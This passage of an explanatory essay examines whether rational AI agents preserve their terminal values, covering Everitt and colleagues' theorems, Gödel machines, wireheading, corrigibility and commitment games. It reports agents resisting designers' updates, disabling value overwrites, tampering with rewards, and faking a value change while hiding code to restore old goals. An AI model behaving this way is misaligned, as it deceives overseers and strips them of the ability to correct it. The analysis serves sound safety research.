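The AI would score 1,000 by its new values if it switched, and it can score only 100 by its old ones. This doesn't show that it would do better by switching, because the two scores come from different utility functions, and the scale of each function is arbitrary. Suppose we count thumbtacks in boxes of 100, so that the new function is v/100. Then 1,000 thumbtacks score only 10, which is less than 100. If we use boxes of ten, the two goals tie at 100.

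The comparison can be reversed without changing what the AI would do or prefer, so it gives the AI no reason to switch. Rescaling doesn't reverse comparisons within a column. If we divide u by 100, keeping the paperclip goal still scores higher than switching, at 1 versus 0.05.

The case would be different if the AI already cared about thumbtacks. Suppose its present utility function gives 1 for each paperclip and 0.2 for each thumbtack. The first row is then worth 100 and the second is worth 5 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 205. The AI would prefer the second outcome, but it could get it by making thumbtacks, without changing its values. When only actions matter, an agent never needs new values to bring about results it already prefers.

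An AI that switched would have an equally good reason not to switch back. It would judge by the thumbtack column, where the choice is between 1,000 and 0. The argument therefore supports keeping whatever values an agent has when it makes the choice. It doesn't show that paperclips are worth more than thumbtacks, or that Gandhi's values are better than a murderer's. A murderer could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

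### Three reasons to judge by present values

Writers who defend the argument tend to run together three reasons that support different parts of it.

One reason for an agent to keep its terminal values is that its future self is a means to its present ends. The more the future self can do, the stronger this reason is. Omohundro points out that a system which changes its goals even subtly may behave badly, from its current perspective, for its entire future, so it should think very carefully before modifying itself. An AI that is about to shut down for good has much less to lose. If it has an hour left and can make only one more paperclip, it loses at most one paperclip by changing its goal. An agent that can rely on others to carry on its work also has much less to lose.

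Another reason for an agent to keep its terminal values is that it has no other standard for deciding whether to change them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point about people. Our current sense of value moves us to tone down the parts of ourselves we find ugly and strengthen the parts we find beautiful. Although natural selection shaped us, we don't choose by asking which parts would spread our genes most widely. A mind that cared about something other than beauty and kindness would choose differently.

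This supports premise 1, but it doesn't show on its own that an agent will keep its values. The people in the example use their current values to decide what to change about themselves. Someone who values kindness and finds that he also enjoys humiliating people may want to lose that enjoyment. The argument works only if he cares only about what his enjoyment leads him to do.

The remaining reason for an agent to keep its terminal values is that a high score under new values is no gain under the old ones. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score, even if it loses every game. If the AI judges the change by its present function, it won't type the command, because it would win fewer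 games once it no longer cared about winning.

An engineer could, however, build an AI that scores each future by the utility function it will have in that future. Such an AI would type the command. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of agent "hedonistic". Premise 1 excludes it by restricting the argument to agents that judge futures by their present values.

People can wish they were easier to please because of values they already hold, so such wishes need not be exceptions to the argument. A woman might gladly take a drug that made her content with a small flat, because she would be happier. If she already values happiness, her present utility function counts her future contentment, and she can weigh it against the drug's other effects. If the drug would also make her content to neglect her children, she has a strong reason to refuse it, however satisfied she would be afterwards.

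### Never, or only by default

Of the authors discussed here, Yudkowsky comes closest to the strongest conclusion someone might draw from this argument, that a rational agent never changes its terminal values. His claims are about highly capable AIs, however, and don't extend to every agent that maximises expected utility. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he predicts that an AI's values will "freeze (forever)" once it is smart enough to improve itself with guaranteed results. As a design goal, he hopes for a Friendly AI, his term for one that is safe and benevolent, which would never change itself in a way that might alter its values, even over a billion successive modifications.

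"Never" is too strong, because the inequality allows changes that make no difference as measured by u. An agent may also accept a risk to its values if it expects the gamble to serve them better. Suppose the paperclip AI finds an upgrade that would double its output from 100 to 200, but with a 0.1 chance of scrambling its goal, in which case it would make only 5. The expected output is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 5 = 180.5 paperclips, so the AI should accept the upgrade. It should accept any risk of scrambling below about 51 per cent. It would prefer a safe upgrade, as Arbital describes, but it may not know how to make one.

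Omohundro, Bostrom and Arbital assert a weaker conclusion, that by default agents won't change their terminal values. Omohundro writes of "almost all systems", and Bostrom, right after stating the argument, describes situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. Arbital's page has "by default" in its title.

To get from the inequality to this conclusion, we also need to know how often the inequality's conditions hold, which we can't work out from the mathematics. Omohundro calls the situations in which a system would want to change its utility function "rare and artificial", but Miller and colleagues think this depends on what other agents are around. They expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, while one that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably modify them.

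The inequality implies that when only actions matter, changing one's values is never better by one's present values. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that can rewrite themselves repeatedly. Their agents may still change in harmless ways, for example by adopting faster code that leads to essentially the same behaviour.

Miller and colleagues propose a more general rule that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by the standard of its current one. This is premise 1 applied to self-modification, and it doesn't depend on premise 5. If an agent's values matter only through its actions, the inequality guarantees that this condition is never met. There is no such guarantee if other people can see and respond to the agent's values, or if the agent has preferences about its own values, so it has to work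 out the expected utility of each change.

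## Proofs about agents that can rewrite their goals

The core inequality covers one choice between keeping a utility function and replacing it. An agent that can rewrite itself faces that choice repeatedly, and after each change it uses its new function to make the next choice. A series of changes might therefore leave it with a utility function that it would never have agreed to adopt at the start.

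In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent has no incentive to change its goals if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how each change will affect its later actions. They also described two kinds of agent, each lacking one of these features, and proved that neither has a reason to protect its goals.

### The model

At each step, the agent acts on the world and picks its utility function for the next step, then receives an observation.

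In this model, a utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every step. The agent adds up these numbers over an endless future, but it multiplies the utility n steps from now by γ^n, where γ (gamma) is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 at the next step, and 0.81 at the step after that.

The agent can pick any function at any step, without penalty. Real machines have fewer options, but the exaggeration is deliberate, because an agent that makes no harmful changes when every change is available won't make them when only some are.

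Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy can take past events into account, so a chess program that plays differently after a hundred losses may still be following the policy it started with.

In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy instead of its next utility function. It has to choose from a list of named policies, such as all computer programs, because no collection of policies can include every possible rule for choosing among its own members.

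### Three agents

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of scoring the future. Let u_t be the agent's utility function at step t, and let h_k be everything it has done in the world and observed up to step k. At step t, each agent takes the option with the highest expected total, where the total adds up one term for every step k from t onwards:

| Agent | Term for step k | Policy it expects its later actions to follow |
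|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) | Its present policy |
| Realistic | γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) | Whatever policy it will have by then |

The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it picks at that step, so it wants its future self to give high scores. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function, but it assumes that it will follow its present plan even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also scores every step with its present function, but it expects a future self with a different function to act differently.

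A designer who gives a program a model of the world in which its actions can never affect the program itself will usually build an ignorant agent without meaning to.

### Two games of chess

The chess player with the faulty text interface shows how the three agents differ. It can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose that it will play two one-step games and doesn't discount the second. Its utility function u is its reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins with probability 0.6 if it tries and 0.1 if it plays carelessly. Typing the command during the first game doesn't use up a move. Afterwards the agent has no reason to try, so we can assume that it plays the second game carelessly.

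| Agent | Score for keeping u | Score for typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | Keeps u |

The hedonistic agent scores both games with the new function, so each counts as 1 whatever the result. It has no reason to play even the first game well, and if it plays both carelessly, it will win only 0.2 games on average.

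The ignorant agent still cares about winning, but it expects to play the second game just as well after typing the command, so it is indifferent between typing the command or not. If it happens to type it, it will win 0.7 games on average instead of 1.2.

The realistic agent predicts, as an informed observer would, that the command would make its future self stop trying, and it counts the loss of half a game as a reason to refuse. During the second game it would have no such reason, because there is no third game to lose. The agent can't run out of future games this way in the full model, where the future never ends.

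### What the theorems establish

By Theorem 14, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to pick the utility function that always returns 1, whatever else the agent does in the world. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can score more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Picking the constant function earns 1 at every step and so reaches this maximum.

Better foresight wouldn't help, because a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted how carelessly it would play after the change would still give every careless game a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues worry that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score and would be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down, and they leave open what would determine which of these happens.

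Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in one change it makes to itself. Neither its present utility function nor the observations it expects depend on such changes. It also predicts its later actions from its present policy, so the change does not affect its forecast, and the sums that give the two policies' values are equal term by term.

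An ignorant agent won't necessarily damage itself, but it sees no disadvantage in doing so. Suppose a Mars rover can save ten minutes by driving over a rock that will wreck its computer. If it is ignorant, it counts the ten minutes saved but expects to drive as well as ever afterwards, so it takes the shortcut.

By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by u, its action at every later step will be as good by u as the action its original policy would have chosen. This holds whatever the agent has observed and whatever policy it has by then.

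The proof is by induction on time steps. The first action is optimal by u because the agent starts with an optimal policy. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a next policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Its original policy would choose better after that observation and at least as well after all the others. Since every observation has some chance of occurring, the new policy has a strictly lower expected value by u than the original one, so an agent acting optimally doesn't pick it. Its next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to every later step.

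The theorem is about picking policies, but it extends to picking utility functions. A realistic agent scores the future with u no matter which utility function it picks, so a new function affects that score only through the policy it would lead to.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since it maximises that function. The theorem also shows that the agent's later versions continue to do well by it, even though they choose the actions and could rewrite themselves in any way. The designers don't have to forbid or penalise changes, which would be hard to do without also ruling out useful ones.

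All three agents maximise something, so maximising alone doesn't give an agent a reason to protect its terminal values.

### Breaking ties

The earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) also describes an agent that picks an action and its next policy together. Its Proposition 4 is that the agent will never pick a different policy if three conditions hold. The agent must discount the future at a constant rate, nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and it must change its policy only when the new one is strictly better, not when the two are equally good.

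Hibbard argues by contradiction. Suppose the agent switches at some point because a rival policy has a strictly higher expected value than its own. Then after at least one possible observation, the rival must do strictly better from that point on. But the agent's own policy by definition picks the best available option after every observation, so no rival can do better.

The proposition depends heavily on the condition about strict improvement. The condition seems like common sense, and Hibbard asks, "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" But as Everitt and colleagues point out, it also makes the proposition hold for ignorant agents. In the chess example, the ignorant agent's two options tie at 1.2. Under Hibbard's rule, it would leave its utility function alone and win 1.2 games on average, without realising that the command would have lowered that average by half a game.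 If it tossed a coin instead, it would type the command half the time.

Hibbard showed, in effect, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Theorem 16 covers every policy that is optimal for a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties between equally good actions, so a tie can lead to a harmless change at worst.

Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent an agent from improving its way of predicting the world. The agent has to compare prediction methods by checking which fits its past observations, and the model already includes this kind of learning. It can't evaluate a more accurate method by looking ahead, because it would have to forecast the benefits with the less accurate one. Utility functions are different, because past observations couldn't show the chess player that it was wrong to want to win.

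### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, requires a proof before it makes any change to itself. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary program for its task, a second program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, environment, code and utility function. When the machine finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than not making it, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, even the proof searcher.

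If the machine doesn't make the rewrite, it keeps searching and may find a better one later. Proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also proves that it is better than waiting. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a routine it will use for years is worth the moment it takes to install the new version.

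The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can replace it too, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. A chess player built this way could type its command only after proving that doing so would lead to more reward than continuing to play with u. As long as its axioms are true, it will never find such a proof.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, which makes a change once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. This version might replace u with 2u + 3, while the strict version would do so only if the change brought some gain, such as faster calculation.

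A realistic agent in Theorem 16 starts with an optimal policy, whereas a Gödel machine can start with a poor one and improve it, which is closer to how any real machine would start. However, a Gödel machine can only make changes that it can prove are improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this limit. The limit makes the machine cautious about changing its terminal values, because it keeps its utility function whenever it can't prove that a change would help.

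### Wireheading

In an experiment from the 1950s, rats neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Writers on artificial intelligence call similar behaviour in machines "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wireheading looks like a counterexample to the argument for keeping one's terminal values, because the agent seems to swap a hard goal for an easy one.

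Suppose the chess player finds another bug, which makes the chess program report a win and send a reward of 1 after every game. The agent's utility function u is the reward it receives, so using this bug is worth 1 + 1 = 2 by u, compared with 1.2 for playing properly. A realistic agent would use the bug. Its utility function would stay the same, and it would have a good reason to protect that function, since a future self with a different one might stop using the bug.

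Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of tampering, in which an agent interferes with evidence or rewards that come from outside, and they point out that their theorem doesn't rule it out. The designers wanted the agent to win, but the function they wrote refers to rewards, so the agent keeps exactly the goal they gave it even as it tampers with its rewards. The earlier worry about inventing a goal to fit the tampering doesn't apply, because the function was in the agent's code before the agent found the bug.

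Typing the command, by contrast, replaces u. But only an agent that scores the future with the function it will have then has a reason to type it, and the argument doesn't apply to such agents. So neither kind of cheating involves an agent that judges by its terminal values, foresees the result, and still gives them up.

Wireheading is still a serious problem for designers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests having the agent treat reward as evidence about what its utility function should be, and constraining its actions so that it has no incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

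Hibbard suggests making utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and because he wants them to be happy, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

In one of his examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next state of a switch that it can observe. The switch may flip at random every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches it therefore guesses right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The agent can also feed itself false observations, but it chooses not to because it would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

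Hibbard supports this approach with two examples, not a general proof. The approach also wouldn't give an agent a reason to keep watching a world it could already predict perfectly.

### What the proofs assume

The realistic agent in Theorem 16 knows exactly what each change will do to it. Everitt and colleagues would like to replace this assumption with an agent that learns what changes do, since an agent that judges by its present values might still type the chess command if it thought the command saved the game. They also leave out changes that the agent doesn't make itself, such as those made by a designer, a rival or an accident.

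The theorem also assumes that the utility function and the agent's observations are modification-independent, so it doesn't cover dealings with someone like the merchant who inspects his customers' values.

The guarantee holds only "on-policy", so it covers only situations the agent could reach by acting as it actually does. Suppose the chess player never opens by moving its king's knight to the edge of the board. It might then adopt a policy that would play terribly after that opening. This wouldn't hurt its results, because no such game will occur. But if a fault in the interface made that move for it, the guarantee would no longer apply.

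The most demanding assumption may be that the agent always chooses optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four ways an agent might fall short of the ideal. If the agent starts with slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate model of its environment, or discounts the future at the wrong rate, the resulting misalignment doesn't grow over time. But if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, the misalignment may grow exponentially.

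Small mistakes could compound. An agent that accepts a slightly worse successor leaves the next choice to that successor, which may make a mistake of its own. If each rewrite kept 99 per cent of the previous version's performance, a hundred rewrites would leave about 37 per cent of the original performance. Theorem 16 rules this out by assuming that the agent never makes the first mistake, which no real agent can be sure of.

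### What a stable goal costs

For the designers, a stable goal is an advantage only if it is the right one. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents. Suppose the chess player's designers decide after the first game that it should play teaching games, which it would win with probability only 0.3. According to u, the second game is worth 0.3 if the agent accepts the update and 0.6 if it doesn't. The agent would therefore give up anything less than 0.3 of a win to prevent the update.

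A realistic agent may also stop learning what people want. The sandwich drone described earlier had no reason to ignore messages, because its fixed utility function already covered how to respond to them. A designer might instead have a program overwrite the agent's utility function whenever new evidence comes in. A realistic agent would judge those future overwrites by its current function, and would prefer to disable them.

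Exploration has the same problem. An agent that always does what seems best may never discover that something else is better, so designers often make it act at random some of the time. If the chess player has to play carelessly in one game out of ten, and its chance of winning a careless game is 0.1, its overall chance of winning a game falls from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The player would remove this requirement if it could. It would still experiment when it expected to gain more from the information than it lost by experimenting, but that may be less often than its designers would like.

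One response is to give the agent a different kind of goal from the start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) accepts that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, and proposes a way to convert goals into "corrigible" ones, which give the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. The method works on any reward function, as long as the original goal doesn't include self-preservation for its own sake. This is compatible with Theorem 16 because the agent still acts on the goal it has. But an agent that already had an ordinary goal might resist the conversion, so designers would do well to convert its goal early.

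### Agents that would not stay as they are

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent that can rewrite its code or build a successor reflectively stable in some respect if it will only make agents that think the same way in that respect. An agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. For example, the realistic chess player is stable in wanting to win but not in exploring at random. Stability isn't good in itself, since an agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that goal.

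A "satisficer" isn't reflectively stable. It accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed level, instead of looking for the highest. In an example from *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

When the satisficer chooses a successor, another satisficer with an expected output of 9 paperclips is good enough. Yudkowsky points out that a satisficer may also approve of building a maximiser, because the maximiser's output would reach the target as well. The satisficer has no objection to the excess, even if the maximiser would make a million paperclips. It might therefore build an agent that always seeks more paperclips, though its designers may have chosen a satisficer to avoid such an agent.

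A satisficer might even give up its terminal value. Suppose a third candidate wants only thumbtacks, but its factory would make 9 paperclips as a by-product. Those 9 paperclips also meet the target, so the satisficer could accept this candidate, while a paperclip maximiser would reject it in favour of the million. The standard argument doesn't cover the satisficer, because the argument's first premise is that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

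An agent whose utility rises with each paperclip up to nine and then stays level still maximises expected utility, so it is not a satisficer in this sense and the argument applies to it. It might not stop once it has nine paperclips, since it could count them repeatedly to make sure that none was missing.

Omohundro and Bostrom meant the argument as a prediction about machines, and some recent studies have looked at whether language models keep their stated values when offered a change. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had reversed, though this doesn't show that they would actively resist such a change. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions they work from. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring, even in a run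 of 101 rewrites, but the study measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked five models to approve or decline hypothetical updates that would replace their preferences or their objective with others that also met the team's requirements. One model mostly refused to answer. When the other four made a decision, they declined new preferences 94 to 100 per cent of the time and a new objective 31 to 97 per cent of the time. This fits the prediction, but they also declined new parameters 38 to 64 per cent of the time, even though their objective and preferences would have stayed the same. The argument doesn't explain why they would decline new parameters, so some of their refusals probably had another cause.

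## When changing a terminal value serves it

The core inequality assumes that an agent's values matter only through the actions they lead to. The proofs make the same assumption through modification-independence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) restates part of this as the condition that the reward function must not itself endorse self-modification. But a utility function that an agent can rewrite must be stored inside the agent, where it takes up memory and other agents may be able to read it. Effects like these can make a different utility function the better choice, even by the standard of the present one.

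Omohundro names three cases of this kind and traces them all to the fact that the utility function exists physically. Bostrom lists four, which overlap with Omohundro's. The defeated machine in the table comes from a later article by Omohundro and isn't one of his three.

| Why the goal matters apart from the agent's actions | Omohundro's example | Bostrom's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| It uses up memory | An agent deletes parts it expects never to use | Storage costs |
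| The agent has preferences about it | A utility function rewards its own replacement | Preferences concerning own goal content |
| Others have preferences about it | A defeated machine accepts new goals | Social preferences |
| Others predict the agent's behaviour from it | A taste for revenge deters attackers | Social signaling |

All of these exceptions violate premise 5, that the agent's values make a difference only through what it does. Premise 1 still holds, since the agent picks whatever it expects to be best by its present values. In a further exception, an agent gets less of what it wants by aiming at it, which can also violate the assumption that an agent is good at maximising its own utility function.

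### Values that cost too much to store

Suppose the paperclip maker's utility function includes a long clause about titanium paperclips. Titanium wire will probably never arrive, so keeping the clause is worth only 1 paperclip on average. If the agent could use the memory that stores the clause to run its machines better and make 3 more paperclips, it would gain a net 2 by deleting the clause.

Bostrom compares the resources needed to store part of a utility function with the chance that it will make a difference. The size of the difference matters too. A clause with a one-in-a-million chance of affecting ten million paperclips is worth 10 paperclips in expectation, so the agent should keep it even if the memory it takes up could be used to make 3.

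Omohundro doubts that this case will come up often. It is also only a mild exception to the rule that an agent should keep its terminal values, because the agent drops only a part of them that it hardly expects to use.

### Values about one's own values

Omohundro gives a deliberately odd example of an agent with a goal about its own goal. The agent's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. It does best by overwriting that function with one that always returns zero. Afterwards it won't care about anything, including whether someone restores the old function, so it should guard against restoration before it makes the change.

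Bostrom gives a more human example, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Suppose a man's utility function adds 10 to any outcome in which he is compassionate. He expects that a compassionate version of him would give away money he would now rather keep, which costs 4 by his present values. Becoming compassionate is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to him. He can't get the 10 by giving the money away while still not caring about anyone. (Some people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, may have a similar wish.)

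Preferences of this kind can also strengthen the case for staying the same, as they do for Gandhi on his island.

### Values that others want changed

An agent may have to accept new values to avoid something worse. Omohundro suggests that a machine defeated in war would rather accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones than be destroyed. A criminal machine might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison, and a very poor one might take money to start caring about a marketer's products. Suppose the paperclip AI will make 50 paperclips if it agrees to value its conquerors' welfare as much as paperclips, but none if it refuses and they destroy it. By its present values, it should agree.

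Miller and colleagues describe a villain with a gun and a "neuroscanner", who can see an agent's utility function and will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes that function. They use this example to answer the objection that an AI never needs new values to get more paperclips, because it could keep its old values and behave as an agent with the new ones would. In the example, the behaviour that leads to the most paperclips includes changing the utility function, so no agent can behave that way and keep its old values.

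The answer depends on whether the villain cares about the values themselves. A marketer probably cares only about promotion and would be satisfied with an enforceable contract, but an inquisitor who wants sincere converts would not.

### Promises and threats

The exception that writers have studied most is commitment. An agent often does worse because nobody believes its promises and threats, and they don't believe them because they can see that it will have no reason to carry them out. Miller and colleagues set out two small games between an AI and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean. To put numbers on them, suppose that Alice can deliver wire to the paperclip AI or keep it. The AI's payoffs are in paperclips, while Alice's are on her own scale:

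| What happens | AI | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the wire and the AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alice delivers the wire and the AI rewards her | 6 | 2 |
| Alice delivers the wire and the AI gives her nothing | 10 | −2 |
| Alice keeps the wire and the AI punishes her | −3 | −5 |

In the promise game, the AI offers to reward Alice if she delivers the wire. But once it has the wire, it prefers 10 paperclips to 6, so it won't reward her. Alice foresees this and keeps the wire, and the AI gets no paperclips.

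Now suppose the AI visibly adds a penalty of 5 to its utility function for any outcome in which it breaks its word. Cheating Alice then scores 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 it gets for rewarding her, so the AI will reward her. Alice can see this, so she delivers the wire, and the AI gets 6 instead of 0 by its original utility function.

In the threat game, the AI says it will punish Alice if she keeps the wire. Without the penalty, it wouldn't carry out the threat, because it would lose 3 paperclips and gain none by punishing her. With the penalty, failing to punish her scores −5 and punishing her scores −3, so it would carry out the threat. Alice would rather deliver the wire for −2 than take a punishment worth −5, so the AI gets 10 paperclips without having to punish her.

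The threat is risky, because the AI will lose 3 paperclips if Alice refuses anyway. By its original values, adding the penalty is still better than doing nothing if the chance that she refuses is below 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Omohundro, who credits Carl Shulman with this kind of case, describes an agent that adds a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and reveals it to a possible attacker.

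Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects the change to make it better off by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first is the basic rule, which they think is necessary and sufficient. The other two describe the circumstances in which they expect the rule to hold. Those two conditions don't fit the storage case, in which an agent can gain by deleting a clause even if no other agents exist.

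An agent that expects to deal with Alice many times might instead protect its reputation by keeping its promises. This weakens the case for changing its values, but Miller and colleagues point out that a single betrayal may be worth more than a reputation. An AI that can rewrite itself also has less to lose by cheating, since it could win back trust afterwards by visibly changing its values. Once people know that it could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

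### When new values backfire

By its original values, the AI would do even better if it only pretended to add the penalty and Alice believed it. It could then take the wire, give Alice nothing, and end up with 10 paperclips. If Alice keeps the wire when she sees through the pretence, pretending yields an expected 10 × (1 − p) paperclips, where p is the chance that she sees through it. A genuine change yields 6, so it is the better option when p is above 0.4.

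Honesty can also be a handicap. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that can't lie will say the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An AI known to be honest loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, while a known liar is always raided and loses 20. If the castle were worth only 30, the honest AI would lose 15 on average and do better than the liar.

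In bargaining, the value of a new goal depends on how many others have adopted it. Two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Miller and colleagues imagine one that visibly cannot bear to get less than $80. An ordinary opponent will probably give it the $80, but two agents like this will get nothing from each other. If two ordinary agents split the money equally, and a fraction x of possible opponents are stubborn, the average results are these:

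- A stubborn agent gets 80 × (1 − x).
- An ordinary agent gets 50 × (1 − x) + 20 × x = 50 − 30x.

The two are equal when x is 0.6, so an agent that can't tell whom it will meet should become stubborn only if fewer than 60 per cent of the others already are.

An agent that wants to refuse all blackmail also has the problem of defining it. Miller and colleagues ask how a demand for $80 of the $100 differs from a café's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. A badly defined aversion to blackmail could stop the agent from buying anything.

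### Two firms

Economists had already studied commitment through other people's preferences. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, points out that a person may get results he prefers by letting an agent with different preferences decide for him. In his example, a firm is considering entering a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight, and once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it. But if the monopolist has already put in charge a manager who would fight regardless of profit, the newcomer stays out and the monopoly survives. Vickers also quotes an older example from the economist Thomas Schelling, the use of "thugs or sadists" to collect extortion money.

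*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzes what happens when two profit-seeking owners can choose their managers' goals. We can think of an owner as an agent's present self and the manager as its future self with new values.

Suppose that the price minus the cost of making each unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. A firm that makes q₁ units while its rival makes q₂ earns a profit of

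(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose the first owner visibly gives her manager a goal that includes a bonus of 3 for each unit made. He maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, so he makes (15 − q₂)/2 units. His rival still makes (12 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold when the first firm makes 6 units and the second makes 3. Each unit now brings in 12 − 9 = 3, so the first firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. (The bonus affects what the manager aims for and isn't part of the profit.)

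The first firm gains because its rival cuts production from 4 to 3. The owner, who wants only profit, earns more with a manager who cares about something besides profit than with one who cares only about profit.

But the other owner can do the same thing. If the second manager's goal includes a bonus of b₂, the first owner's best choice is

b₁ = (12 − b₂)/4

This gives 3 when the rival has no bonus. When both owners choose this way, each settles on 2.4.

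| Bonuses | Units made | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| None for either firm | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 for the first firm only | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 for both firms | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both firms end up worse off than if neither had been able to change its manager's goal. But neither owner can earn more by going back to pure profit alone. If one did while her rival kept his bonus of 2.4, she would earn only 10.24.

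The goals an owner should choose depend on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that if firms set prices instead of quantities, owners will want managers who hold back on sales, because a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Suppose production costs nothing and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both managers maximise profit, they charge 4 and each firm earns 32. If each owner instead chooses the penalty on sales that suits her best, the managers charge about 4.36 and each firm earns about 33.3, so both firms gain at their customers' expense.

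*Observable Contracts* (1991) shows that delegation can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium of the game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could gain without someone else losing. This could also help our two firms that compete on quantity, since one such outcome is for each to make 3 units and earn 18. Simple bonuses don't lead them to that outcome, so the kinds of goals an agent can adopt matter as well as its freedom to adopt them.

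### Why the rival has to see the change

If the first owner gives her manager the bonus in secret, the rival still makes 4 units. The manager makes (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, each unit brings in 12 − 9.5 = 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without the bonus. All of the gain came from the rival's response, and the rival won't respond to a bonus it doesn't know about or suspect.

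Showing the rival a contract also isn't enough if the owner can secretly replace it. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* finds that the strategic effects of delegation disappear unless the parties can credibly guarantee that they have no hidden agreements. An agent that can rewrite itself has the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might show everyone its new utility function while hiding a program that will later restore the old one. Once it had its new values, the agent wouldn't want the old ones restored, so it would spend resources searching for any such program its past self might have left. Others would also worry about such a program and trust the change less.

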